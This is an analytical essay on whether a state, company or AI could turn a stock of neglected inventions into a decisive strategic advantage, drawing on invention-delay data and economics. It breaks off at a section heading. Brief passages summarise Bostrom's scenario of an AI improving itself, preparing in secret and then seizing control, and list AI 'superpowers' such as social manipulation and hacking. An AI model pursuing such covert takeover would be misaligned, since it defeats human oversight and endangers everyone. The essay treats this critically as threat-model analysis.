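# Unrealised advances and decisive technological advantage

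## The argument and its four premises

An unrealised advance is a technology or institution that people could make work with existing knowledge, materials and skills, but that nobody has made or that hardly anyone uses. Because such advances seem abundant, some writers conclude that a state, company or advanced AI system much better than others at developing them could acquire a great many in a short time, and so become too powerful for anyone to resist.

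The idea developed mainly in writing about machine intelligence. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the first essay in a series on how such dominance might come about, traces it to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good suggested that a machine more intelligent than any person would also be better at designing machines, so each machine could build a more intelligent one, leaving people far behind. The terms now used for the idea come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Ten years later the idea entered debates about national policy, largely through *Situational Awareness*, an essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expected the United States and China to race for such systems. Even *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which warns against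 a race, acknowledges that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could turn the present system, in which no one rules over the states, into a hierarchy.

Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A large stock of unrealised advances exists.
2. A capable actor could develop many of them much faster than others could.
3. That actor could keep the results from its rivals for long enough.
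4. The resulting lead would bring decisive power.

Therefore an actor able to develop advances quickly could gain power that no one else could resist.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Without a large stock of unrealised advances, a fast developer soon runs out of things to develop and has to wait for new science like everyone else. If the stock exists but all competitors draw on it at the same speed, nobody pulls ahead. If a developer's results leak within weeks, its rivals can use them too. Even a developer that keeps a wide lead may be unable to coerce a country with nuclear missiles.

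Some arithmetic makes the dependence plainer. The probability that all four premises hold is

P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3).

Suppose, as an illustration rather than an estimate, that the probabilities for the four premises are 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Their product is 0.108, or about 11 per cent. Certainty about premise 1 would raise it only to 12 per cent, while doubling the figure for premise 4 would double the result. Even a long and convincing list of neglected inventions would therefore do little to persuade a reader who doubts the later premises.

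The word "given" matters in that formula because treating the four premises as independent would make the conclusion look less likely than it is. For example, an actor that could do a century's research in a year would need to keep its secrets only briefly, so anyone who accepts a strong form of premise 2 should also think premise 3 more likely. The product also covers only one route to dominance, since a single weapon might be enough without a large stock of advances.

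Published versions of the argument divide it differently. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a version in which advanced AI leads to new weapons and other technologies, which give the leader an advantage it can hold or widen indefinitely. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, finds two parts: AI that automates AI research gets much better very quickly, and enough of that AI then builds extraordinary technologies within a few years. Epoch AI considers the first part quite plausible, but complains that almost nobody has worked out how hard any particular technology in the second would be to build. Premises 1 and 2 depend on the answer. Mateusz, writing for the organisation Convergence Analysis, separates a theoretical thesis from a practical one. A reader can accept the theoretical thesis, that some achievable AI technology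 would give a superpower this kind of advantage, but reject the practical thesis, that the United States could get it in present conditions and soon enough to justify the investment.

### Bostrom's terms

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable" the leading project or actor "to achieve complete world domination". An actor that could dominate the world in this way has a decisive strategic advantage whether or not it would choose to do so.

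If the holder did use it, the result could be a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) describes as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can stop any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. A technological breakthrough could lead to a singleton by giving one agency a decisive lead, which it could use to prevent others from catching up. On this account, premise 3 does not depend on secrecy alone, because a leader might keep its lead by force. However, it would then need some of the power that premise 4 is supposed to establish.

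Other authors set different thresholds, so they can easily talk past one another. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) requires that the holder could get its way across all levers of power and sustain that position indefinitely, and doubts that anyone could, given the threat of retaliation. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* requires the ability to halt every other actor's development of stronger technology while continuing one's own, and a plausible political will to do so. A disease that would kill nearly everyone would therefore not qualify for a democracy, though a terrorist group might be willing to use it. The threshold also changes over time. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have allowed world domination in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today.

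Bostrom's book also lists six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control. *Superintelligence 8*, notes for an online reading group on the book, gives them as intelligence amplification, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Technology research, the ability to create military force, surveillance or space transport, is the closest to premise 2. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. An actor over that threshold in technology research could out-invent everyone else combined, but the argument would still need premise 3, because copying a finished device is often easier than inventing it.

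Rapid progress by itself does not establish premise 2. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. This claim concerns society as a whole, and several competitors might speed up together. Faster progress does, however, make a lead of any given length more significant. At ten times the old pace, a follower three months behind lacks advances that would once have taken two and a half years. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cautions that very advanced AI might be decisive against rivals who have only today's systems, but not against rivals slightly behind the leader. The central question is then how large a gap an actor can open.

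Even a large technological lead has to be turned into a practical advantage. *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that winning an AI race guarantees no economic, social or military benefit unless the winner has a theory of how the lead will produce profit or victory.

### A conjecture without dates

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) proposes a "technological completion conjecture", which seems at first to supply premise 1. The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Bostrom counts techniques, processes and institutions as technology, so the term covers tractors, double-entry bookkeeping and *Robert's Rules of Order*, a manual for running meetings.

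The conjecture holds that for each important capability there is some date by which somebody will have it. It sets no limit on how late that date may be, so a capability that arrives in ten thousand years satisfies it as well as one that arrives next year. In Bostrom's account, research funding may bring one capability forward and leave another behind, but the neglected one arrives later, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and understanding have made it so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Slow development would therefore not make the conjecture false. It would be false if some possible technology stayed out of reach even after indefinitely long effort, or if people never developed one that they could have.

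So the conjecture supports the argument less than it seems to. It covers technologies that are physically possible but far beyond present skill, whereas premise 1 needs advances that are feasible now. As Bostrom notes, it also allows that people may obtain a capability and never use it. Finally, it suggests that those behind should in time obtain whatever the leader has today, unless the leader stops them or development ends.

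In March 2015 Katja Grace, who ran the reading group, asked its members how long "eventually" usually takes. Do people develop things about as soon as the cost stops being prohibitive, or are they often held up because nobody has had the idea? She proposed a game of finding as many things as possible that somebody could profitably have developed much earlier than anyone did. Her starting list, which she said she had not looked into, included wheeled luggage, which she dated to the 1970s, long after people had both wheels and luggage. It also included the hot-air balloon, which first carried people in 1783, although paper lanterns apparently flew on the same principle before AD 200. Another example was penicillin, which became a medicine decades after many scientists had noticed, by the 1870s, that particular moulds stopped bacteria from growing. She also listed the wheel in the Americas,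 which toymakers seem to have used long before anyone used it for serious transport.

Some readers thought the wheel was of little use in mountains and forests without draught animals. Others replied that a wheelbarrow needs neither an animal nor a long road, and saves a great deal of labour on a building site. The dispute depends on Grace's word "profitably", since an invention that would have lost its maker money was not really a missed opportunity. Anecdotes like these cannot establish the typical delay before something is invented, which has to be measured across many inventions.

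An old idea also does not count while the means to build it are missing. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian rocket theorist, calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, and *The missing half of AI futurism debates* notes that 41 years passed before a rocket reached space. For much of that time the engineering did not exist, so those years are not part of the wait for the invention.

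### Four ways for an advance to be missing

A feasible advance may be missing because nobody has thought of it. No one can name a present-day case, so any example has to come from the past and can only be tentative. The handcart in ancient Mexico is a fair candidate. People there made wheeled toys, but archaeologists have found no sign that anyone used wheels to move loads.

In other cases, someone has had the idea but nobody has built it. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician, designed an improved mechanical calculator in the late 1840s. The design stayed on paper until 1991, when the Science Museum in London built the machine's calculating section to tolerances that workshops of Babbage's time could have met.

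Other advances already exist, but few people use them. An international standards body published a design for a universal household plug in 1986, but only a few countries have adopted it, so travellers still carry adaptors.

Finally, people may choose to refuse an advance. New Jersey banned drivers from filling their own petrol tanks in 1949 and kept the ban after every other American state had allowed self-service. Larger cases are common. *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, a summary of an economist's essay, attributes much of the difficulty in American energy and transport to regulation, and less to technology.

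The distinction matters because each state calls for a different ability. An actor that reasons unusually well has its best chance with advances nobody has thought of, and these are also the easiest to keep secret, since rivals do not know what to look for. An unbuilt design needs engineers, money and perhaps a factory. Better reasoning helps much less with the universal plug, whose design is already public, because the hard part is persuading millions of people to change their sockets. With no secret to keep, a leader stays ahead only as long as the same obstacles hold back its rivals. Actors who can change the rule, or are willing to break it, have the advantage with refused advances. A count of unrealised advances that mixes all four states will therefore exaggerate how much an actor could achieve through better reasoning alone. The count also needs weighting for premise 4, because even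 a large number of minor advances, such as improvements to luggage, would not alter the balance of power.

### Who might gain the lead

States are the most familiar candidates, and much of the recent debate concerns the United States and China. Companies come next. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, laboratories that achieved superintelligence could launch cyberattacks, wield political influence or devise new weapons to seize power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also includes a single person among the candidates. Bostrom's book considers an AI system that acts for itself, improving its own abilities, preparing in secret and then moving openly. That last case requires the AI to act as one party. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, observes that the copies of an AI program could together far surpass humanity without giving anyone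 a decisive advantage, because different owners might control different copies.

Size is the plainest reason why a small group may be unable to gain an advantage that a state could. In a contribution to Grace's notes, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need a roughly 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He added in the discussion that even this would leave the team with a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. One reader objected that a project need not outproduce everybody if it can steal, or if it aims only at the armies. Christiano thought a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets taken by force than to start taking other people's. He allowed one exception, which he judged not too likely, in which a resource such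 as AI research capacity suddenly became far more important and a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources ended up with 90 per cent.

Small groups usually gain more by selling an invention than by keeping it to themselves, which is one way they lose a technological lead. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2019 that a leader might instead hoard its discoveries while using everyone else's.

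A small group must also contend with its own government. When one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs, Grace replied that this would still have been hard for any small group inside the project. The scientists had the knowledge, but they didn't control the government's bombers, factories or police. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* makes a related distinction between public and covert capabilities. A state can announce a new weapon and use the threat of it to coerce others. A laboratory with a secret swarm of drones loses its advantage once the state learns of it, so it has to use the weapon rather than bargain with it. Premise 3 is therefore harder for a company to satisfy than for a country, because the company must hide its results from its own government as well as from competitors.

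Some routes are easier for a small group. Building a cyberweapon takes only a computer, rather than the enriched uranium or plutonium needed for a nuclear weapon. Far fewer people may control a project than work on it, a distinction Bostrom makes in the same chapter. A handful of officials or executives could in principle gain a state's advantage by taking over the state. Dictators have always had to keep supporters who might desert them, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that an automated army and bureaucracy, built to obey one person, would remove that check.

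## How long inventions wait after they become possible

The existence of a large stock of unrealised advances depends mainly on how long inventions wait after they become possible. If people make almost everything within a few years of its becoming feasible, there can be few unrealised advances at any one time, whereas if the usual wait is a century, a fast developer would find a great many to make.

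In *Ideas Behind Their Time*, a 2010 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed ideas that people could have had much earlier but did not. He contrasted them with ideas ahead of their time, like Leonardo da Vinci's helicopter, and ideas "in the air", which several people have at once. One of his examples was the randomised trial, in which chance decides who receives a treatment. Tabarrok thought that Aristotle or one of his students might have recommended it, and that it would have changed the world. Another was experimental economics, which Adam Smith could have started but which took off only in the 1960s. Such ideas face an objection that other new ideas avoid, which is that if they were any good, someone would already have tried them.

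In May 2026 Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter *Construction Physics*, tried to find out how common such long waits are.

### Potter's estimates

Potter asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, when people could first have made each of about 190 inventions dating from 1800 to 1970, and obtained dates for 166. He had compiled the list a year earlier from a Wikipedia timeline limited to inventions with a profound, global and lasting effect.

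Each invention received two dates. The earliest plausible date is when somebody could first conceivably have succeeded. The straightforward date comes later, when the necessary knowledge and parts were readily available. An invention counted as feasible if a capable workshop of the period could have produced a working version within five years.

The earliest plausible date fell within 50 years of the actual date for 64 per cent of the inventions, and the straightforward date did so for 90 per cent. Measured from the earliest plausible date, 18 per cent waited between 50 and 100 years and another 18 per cent waited more than a century, or about 30 inventions in each group. Waits became shorter after 1900.

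Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time: Part Two* (2026) concludes that most useful technologies arrive quite quickly once they are possible, which Tabarrok found reassuring. One example is the aeroplane. Powered flight required an engine that was powerful for its weight, and such engines appeared around 1880. The earliest feasible date for powered flight was therefore the late 1880s, about fifteen years before the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

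Of the three inventions that Tabarrok picks out as very far behind their time, two are medical (the stethoscope and general anaesthesia) and the third is reinforced concrete. Canning and the Jacquard loom, which wove patterns automatically from punched cards, were somewhat less far behind. None of the five is electrical or electronic, as one would expect, because an invention that depends on new science cannot have been feasible for long. The Roots of Progress, a project on the history of technology, notes that the telegraph followed very soon after the physical theory of electromagnetism. A growing share of science-based inventions may also partly explain why waits shortened after 1900.

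The dates are a model's judgements, made with hindsight. Someone who knows the right design can easily underestimate how hard it was to find, or overlook a small part that nobody could yet make. Either mistake would put the feasible date too early and make the wait look too long. The dates could also be too late, because histories of an invention tend to trace a chain of precursors up to the inventor, and a model trained on them may treat every link as necessary. Potter published his prompt and the full output for each invention, so specialists can check each date. The answer also changes from 64 to 90 per cent depending on what "possible" means.

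The workshop test is also biased. It can overstate the wait, because the first working version of a device may be useless. Hero of Alexandria described a small working steam turbine, the aeolipile, in the first century, but by one analysis that The Roots of Progress' *Epistemic standards* cites, James Watt's steam engine produced a quarter of a million times more torque. Dating the steam engine from the aeolipile gives a wait of some seventeen centuries, and for nearly all of that time nobody could have pumped out a mine with steam. The light bulb is a less extreme case, since bulbs before Edison's gave light but burned out quickly or needed expensive platinum.

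### The bicycle and the wheeled suitcase

According to Jason Crawford, who founded The Roots of Progress, anyone who says that an invention could have come much earlier must rule out every part, material and manufacturing process as the obstacle. They must also show that the finished product would have been cheap and reliable enough for people to use.

Showing that an invention could not have come earlier is often easier than showing that it could have. Crawford's model case is the electronic computer. Armies and businesses badly wanted fast calculation, and inventors had already built machines that worked but were too slow. ENIAC, completed in 1945, used vacuum tubes and multiplied over 2,000 times faster than an electromechanical machine of the same period. Crawford is therefore confident that nobody could have built a practical computer before the vacuum tube amplifier of 1907.

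The bicycle is a harder case, and Crawford (2019) changed his mind about it. Inventors had wanted a horseless vehicle for centuries. In the early 1400s the Venetian engineer Giovanni Fontana described a four-wheeled carriage that its driver would power by pulling a loop of rope. A French mathematics book of 1696 set the design of such a vehicle as a problem. Jean-Pierre Blanchard built one that travelled a dozen miles from Paris to Versailles. These machines all followed the design of a carriage, and were presumably too heavy to be practical.

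Karl von Drais, a forest official in Baden, also began with four wheels. In 1817 he tried two, one behind the other, and produced a running machine that the rider pushed along with his feet. According to IEEE Spectrum, he covered nearly 16 kilometres on it in little more than an hour, faster than a typical horse-drawn carriage. Its frame was wood and its tyres were iron. The Romans had both materials, but that alone does not show that they could have built one.

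Nick Szabo, a reader of Crawford's, then pointed out that the machine reportedly had brass ball bearings, a much newer technology that may have been essential for reducing friction. If so, this easily overlooked part makes the earliest feasible date many centuries later.

The length of the wait also depends on which machine counts as the bicycle. French makers were fitting pedals by the 1860s. The high front wheel followed around 1870, the first commercially successful bicycle with a chain in 1885, and the inflatable tyre in 1888. The later machines needed vulcanised rubber, which dates from 1839, and probably light, accurate chains that earlier metalworkers could not have made at a reasonable price. The wait was therefore a few decades at most for the bicycle with a chain, but it could have been much longer for the running machine, depending on when suitable bearings became available.

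Writers disagree about how much poor roads delayed the bicycle. IEEE Spectrum gives the shortage of hard surfaces as one reason Drais's machine was impractical. Crawford thinks roads mattered but were not the answer, since people could ride on dirt, and roads improved partly because cyclists demanded it. He first looked for the deepest explanation in economics and culture. In a later Roots of Progress essay, *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, he says that materials, manufacturing and market size explain the delay fairly well, and that it no longer surprises him.

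The wheeled suitcase looks more promising because it has so few parts. Furniture makers were already fitting castors in the eighteenth century, but Bernard Sadow, an American luggage executive, did not apply for his patent on a suitcase with four castors and a pulling strap until 1970. The upright case with two wheels and a telescopic handle followed in 1987. To meet Crawford's standard, somebody would have to show that earlier makers could have produced small wheels that carried a full suitcase over kerbs and rough pavements without breaking, at a price travellers would pay. They would also have to show that enough travellers walked long distances on smooth floors without a porter. The Roots of Progress lists wheeled luggage among the cases that still need a more convincing analysis.

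In his later essay, Crawford starts counting the wait for an invention only once it is technically possible and somebody is willing to pay for it. He considers suitcase wheels a niche product whose lateness hardly needs explaining.

The flying shuttle, which John Kay invented in 1733, is a much stronger example. It let a weaver send the thread across the loom faster. Skilled workers had been weaving for some five thousand years, and Kay added only some wood and string. He used it on wool, England's main industry since the Middle Ages. The historian Anton Howes could find no technical or economic obstacle to inventing it earlier. Potter's list begins in 1800 and so excludes the shuttle, which means his figures may miss some of the longest waits.

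Other apparent gaps shrink when somebody looks into them. Naval signal flag systems became possible much later than it might seem, because sailors could not read distant flags without telescopes. Howes pointed this out after Crawford wondered why navies adopted such systems only in the late 1700s, when the need was obvious and they seemed to require only coloured cloth. Tabarrok has seen the gap shrink in several of the standard examples, though he thinks a few good ideas really could have come much earlier.

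Crawford now expects a wait of some years for a recent invention, several decades for one from the eighteenth or nineteenth century, and centuries for anything older. He could not immediately think of an exception. He considers the gap of more than fifty years between Thomas Newcomen's steam engine and Watt's perfectly ordinary. But premise 1 depends on how long the wait was, not on whether it surprises historians. If the workshops of the 1730s could have built Watt's engine, a faster developer could have had it decades early.

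### Simultaneous discovery

Independent discoveries of the same thing are another line of evidence, one that does not require guessing when an invention became feasible. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton assembled 261 cases and concluded that independent discovery by several people is the rule. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton regarded a discovery with only one discoverer as a race in which the winner had forestalled the others.

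Simultaneous discovery suggests that waits are short, because long waits would make it an unlikely coincidence. Suppose an invention has been feasible for a century, and two people each invent it at a random moment during that time. The chance that they do so within two years of each other is about 4 per cent. If the invention has been feasible for just four years, the chance is 75 per cent. So when two people invent the same thing at about the same time, something has probably changed shortly before.

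Several people can, however, arrive at the same invention at about the same time long after it became possible, perhaps because demand has risen or a piece of news has prompted them to think about it. Two American practitioners, working separately, first used ether in operations in 1842 and 1846, yet general anaesthesia is one of Tabarrok's clearest examples of an idea far behind its time.

Lists of examples also can't show how common multiple invention is, because their compilers don't count inventions that had only one inventor. Potter addressed this in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), for which he first drew up his list. Of about 190 inventions, 105 had attracted more than one apparently independent effort, and in 72 cases more than one effort succeeded or came close.

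Some of the 105 are weak evidence for short waits. Potter counted a description of a workable idea even if nobody built it. Julius Lilienfeld patented something like a transistor in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs filed its patent, but he almost certainly could not have made one work with the materials of the time. Potter also counted serious attempts that failed. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831, which suggests the problem was difficult rather than neglected. The 72 successes and near-successes, 38 per cent of the list, are better evidence for short waits.

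The legal scholar Mark Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show that two or more teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. Potter's count does not support "almost all", because he found no second effort of any kind for 85 of his inventions. He also found little change in the rate between 1800 and 1970. This is somewhat at odds with his later finding that waits became shorter after 1900, since shorter waits should produce more near-simultaneous inventions. Perhaps news of a success now reaches rivals sooner, and they stop before they finish.

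Independent discovery is far rarer for less important ideas. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews studies of scientific papers and patents. In a 1966 survey of almost 2,000 academics, 1.2 per cent said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were on average halfway through their projects, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. A study of structural biology, where researchers deposit their results in a confidential database before publication, found independent discovery for 2.9 per cent of proteins. For patents, Clancy's rough upper estimate is that 8 per cent of inventions are reinvented over the following decade.

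If the chance that somebody makes a discovery is the same every year, the average wait is one divided by that chance, so these rates imply very different waits. A chance of 2 to 3 per cent a year gives an average of 33 to 50 years, and 8 per cent per decade gives about 125 years. Clancy supposes that the chance for an important idea might be 10 per cent a year, which would give an average of only 10 years. The 10 per cent is an assumption, but there is good evidence that important ideas are likely to be found sooner. In structural biology, the proteins whose features predicted the most citations attracted many more research groups.

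Ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards are most at risk of a long wait, because few people work on them. Potter replies that his list includes such inventions and still shows many multiples, though he calls this weak evidence unless somebody separates them from inventions whose importance was clear beforehand. Merton (1963) had already noted in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that historians know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed. A discovery that looks inevitable may have required dozens of people to attempt it.

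The Cold War provided something close to an experiment, because Soviet and American mathematicians worked partly cut off from each other. For decades, each side failed to discover some of the other's results. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. After the barriers fell, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. Evidently, able people with much the same background knowledge can miss good results for a generation, at least in specialised fields.

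### From waits to a stock

A rule from the study of queues, which the American researcher John Little proved in 1961, converts waits into a stock:

stock = arrival rate × mean wait

If ten customers an hour enter a shop and each stays for half an hour, the shop holds five customers on average. The same arithmetic applies to unrealised advances, which enter the stock when they become feasible and leave it when somebody makes them.

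Potter's list has 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970, or about 1.1 a year. If the mean wait was 20 years, about 22 major inventions would have been waiting at any time. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because the 20-year wait is assumed and the 1.1 is the rate at which inventions were made. That equals the rate at which they became possible only if the number waiting stayed roughly constant.

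Potter's percentages allow a rough check on the assumption. By the earliest plausible dates, 18 per cent of inventions waited at least 100 years and another 18 per cent waited at least 50, so the mean wait is at least 27 years even if the others did not wait. By the straightforward dates, 10 per cent waited at least 50 years, so the mean is at least 5 years.

| Basis for the mean wait | Mean wait in years | Major inventions waiting |
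|---|---|---|
| Assumed for illustration | 20 | about 22 |
| Potter's earliest plausible dates | at least 27 | about 30 or more |
| Potter's straightforward dates | at least 5 | about 6 or more |

The stock of major inventions in this period was therefore probably in the tens, unless only straightforward inventions are counted. An actor that made all 22 inventions in the illustration at once would gain 20 years of ordinary progress in major inventions. That would be a large advantage in many industries, but it could happen only once. Further gains would depend on new science and on how much each new technology helped make the next one possible.

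Slow inventions make up a larger share of the stock than of the list. Suppose nine inventions in ten wait 10 years and the tenth waits 110. The mean wait is again 20 years and the stock is again 22, but about 12 of the 22 are slow inventions. Tabarrok can therefore be right that most inventions arrive soon after they become possible, even though most of those waiting at any given moment are slow ones.

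The figure may not hold today. If waits have kept shrinking since 1900, the current stock of unrealised advances could be smaller. But many more people now work in research, so more advances may become feasible each year. Potter's list ends in 1970, so it can't show which effect is larger.

It also leaves out everything that nobody has yet invented, because a wait enters the data only when it ends. An advance that became feasible in 1900 and is still unmade has waited 126 years, but the average excludes it. This omission makes waits look too short, whereas the weak workshop test makes them look too long, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The omission could easily matter. If people had failed to make one in ten of the major inventions that became feasible between 1800 and 1970, about 21 would still have been uninvented in 1970, enough to double the stock in the illustration.

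## Why feasible advances stay undeveloped

Many feasible advances stay undeveloped because the people who could develop them would lose money, break a rule or have to persuade millions of others to change at the same time. Greater skill helps far more with some of these obstacles than with others.

### Failures that offer nobody a profit

Tabarrok objected that if old but untried ideas were any good, someone would already have tried them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and decision theory, wrote *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) largely to work out when that objection is sound. Its opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, starts with a joke in which one economist sees a $20 note on the pavement and another replies that it can't be real because somebody would have picked it up. Yudkowsky points out that people do find notes on quiet streets, but that a note left for hours on the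 floor of New York's Grand Central Station would probably be fake or glued down.

Errors in the prices of heavily traded shares rarely last, because thousands of well-paid people search for them, and anyone who finds one can make a fortune by trading on it, which also corrects the price. Other systems lack this mechanism. Yudkowsky therefore distinguishes an inadequate system, which fails to produce good results within its reach, from an exploitable one, in which an individual can gain by spotting the failure. A system can be badly inadequate without being exploitable.

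Yudkowsky's main example is Japan's central bank. He argued that the Bank of Japan created too little money before 2013, and that this cost the country trillions of dollars in lost growth. Investors who agreed could not profit, because share prices already reflected the bad policy. Only the bank could change the policy, and its governors earned no bonus when the economy grew. So the error could persist even though economists, including Nobel laureates, had criticised it in print. In 2013 a new governor, under pressure from a new prime minister, set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reports that real growth then reached 2.3 per cent, after a period of falling output, and takes this as confirmation.

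Critics have attacked this part of the book most effectively. *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* argues that the Japanese example is mistaken and that the mistake undermines a key point of the book. Japan's real growth averaged only about 1 per cent a year from 2013 to 2017, which is hard to explain if the economy had merely been short of money. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that the Bank of Japan never went as far as he wanted. If they are right, his diagnosis remains untested, so the example is not evidence that an outsider saw what the experts had missed.

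Another objection is that the bank is free to ignore politicians so that governments can't print money before elections. A law that made a central bank independent except when it is wrong would be hard to write, so some apparent failures are a consequence of having an institution that is worth having.

The distinction survives these criticisms because it does not depend on whether the bank was wrong. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who disagrees with Yudkowsky on other matters, praised the book's account of how bureaucracies fail, calling it "a little gem" (*Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*). But the distinction creates a problem for premise 1, because failures that nobody can exploit are also hard to confirm. A trader who thinks a share is mispriced soon finds out by making or losing money, whereas a critic of a central bank may never find out. Any list of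 such failures is therefore likely to contain errors.

Even a capable actor may be unable to exploit the failures it finds. A later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, warns against assuming that a problem is exploitable because one can name the broken incentive behind it. In Japan the diagnosis was already public, so a better economist could have added little without authority over the bank. Lack of authority is also an obstacle to many voting reforms, which need the votes of politicians who won under the old rules.

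### The developer captures too little of the value

Even where anyone is free to develop an advance, the inventor pays the whole cost and receives only part of the value. Competitors copy the invention, prices fall, and customers get most of the benefit. The American economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had captured about 2.2 per cent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001.

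Suppose an advance would be worth $1 billion to society and would cost $50 million to develop. At a capture of 2.2 per cent, the developer would receive $22 million and lose $28 million, so a sensible company leaves the advance alone. In general a private developer goes ahead only if

capture × social value > cost of development.

If developers capture 2.2 per cent of an advance's value, as Nordhaus estimated, the advance must be worth about 45 times what it costs for them to break even. That multiple is too high, because Nordhaus counted only profits above the normal return on investment. His figure is also an average over the whole economy. The maker of a patented drug may capture far more than 2.2 per cent of its value, while the developer of a management practice that anyone can imitate may capture almost nothing.

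New uses for old, unpatented drugs can go untested because no company has much reason to pay for a large trial when every other manufacturer could then sell the drug for that use. In 2020 a publicly funded British trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades, cut deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators by about a third. The British government could justify paying for the trial because it cared about the patients and did not need to earn the money back from sales.

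A capable developer can partly overcome this obstacle by cutting its costs. If it could develop the $1 billion advance for $5 million, it would make $17 million. But the rest of society, including the developer's rivals, would receive $978 million of the value. An actor could develop a large backlog of such advances and make everyone richer without pulling far ahead of anyone. To gain a lead, it would have to capture more of the value, for example by keeping the advances to itself.

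### The knowledge sits in separate groups

Sometimes all the knowledge needed for an invention exists, but no one person or team has it all. The maser, the forerunner of the laser, is a well-known case. It amplifies microwaves using molecules that hold extra energy. A passing microwave triggers each molecule to release that energy as another wave in step with the first. If the maser feeds part of its output back through the molecules, the process sustains itself and produces a very pure signal.

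Albert Einstein described stimulated emission in 1917, and physicists who studied quantum theory knew about it. Radio engineers had known since the 1910s how to sustain a signal by feeding an amplifier's output back into it. Charles Townes, an American physicist, was one of the few people with much experience of both subjects, because he had spent the Second World War designing radar systems at Bell Laboratories. He thought of the maser in 1951, and he and two colleagues at Columbia University had one working in 1954, although two senior physicists in his department had urged him to give up.

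The maser was feasible for much less than the 37 years between Einstein's paper and the first working device. Building one also required good microwave equipment, and physicists only began measuring how ammonia, the gas Townes used, absorbs microwaves in 1934. Radar work then greatly improved the equipment. Joseph Weber in the United States and Nikolay Basov and Alexander Prokhorov in the Soviet Union independently reached similar ideas within a few years of Townes. Simultaneous inventions like this suggest that something had recently changed, in this case probably that many physicists had learned electronics during the war. The separation of knowledge may have delayed the maser by a decade or so, but is unlikely to have delayed it by a generation.

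A capable actor has its best prospects where an advance depends on combining knowledge from separate fields. A person or machine familiar with every field could notice combinations that specialists miss. The information scientist Don Swanson tried to find such combinations by linking medical papers that never cited one another. Nobody has to give permission for this, but the idea must still be developed. After conceiving the maser, Charles Townes needed about three years, a laboratory and a military research budget to build it.

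### Everyone must move together

Yudkowsky considers bad Nash equilibria the most important cause of failure in his chapter on what he calls Moloch's toolbox. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing their behaviour while everyone else carries on as before. A group can be stuck in one even when every member would prefer another.

Suppose people use an old standard that is worth 10 to each of them when everybody uses it. A new one would be worth 15, and either standard loses value in proportion as fewer people use it. Someone who switches alone gives up 10 and receives nothing. If a share *x* of people have already switched, the next person gains by joining them when

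15*x* > 10(1 − *x*),

which is true once *x* is above 0.4. The new standard would therefore spread by itself after 40 per cent had adopted it, but no individual has a reason to be among the first.

Sweden faced a problem of this kind with its roads. Its neighbours drove on the right and most Swedish cars had their steering wheels on the left, yet Swedes drove on the left. A driver who switched sides alone would have caused a crash. In a 1955 referendum, 83 per cent of voters chose to keep driving on the left. Parliament later overruled them, and early on 3 September 1967 the whole country changed sides at once.

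The Swedish government needed legal authority and years of preparation rather than a brilliant idea. A more capable actor would escape such traps mainly within its own organisation, where it can order everyone to change on the same day, though even there employees may resist. Outside its organisation, it could subsidise the first 40 per cent to switch, but it might never recover the cost. A population of AI copies working for a single owner might coordinate far more easily than a human company, but would still have to deal with customers and governments that had not switched.

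### Norms and the case of geoengineering

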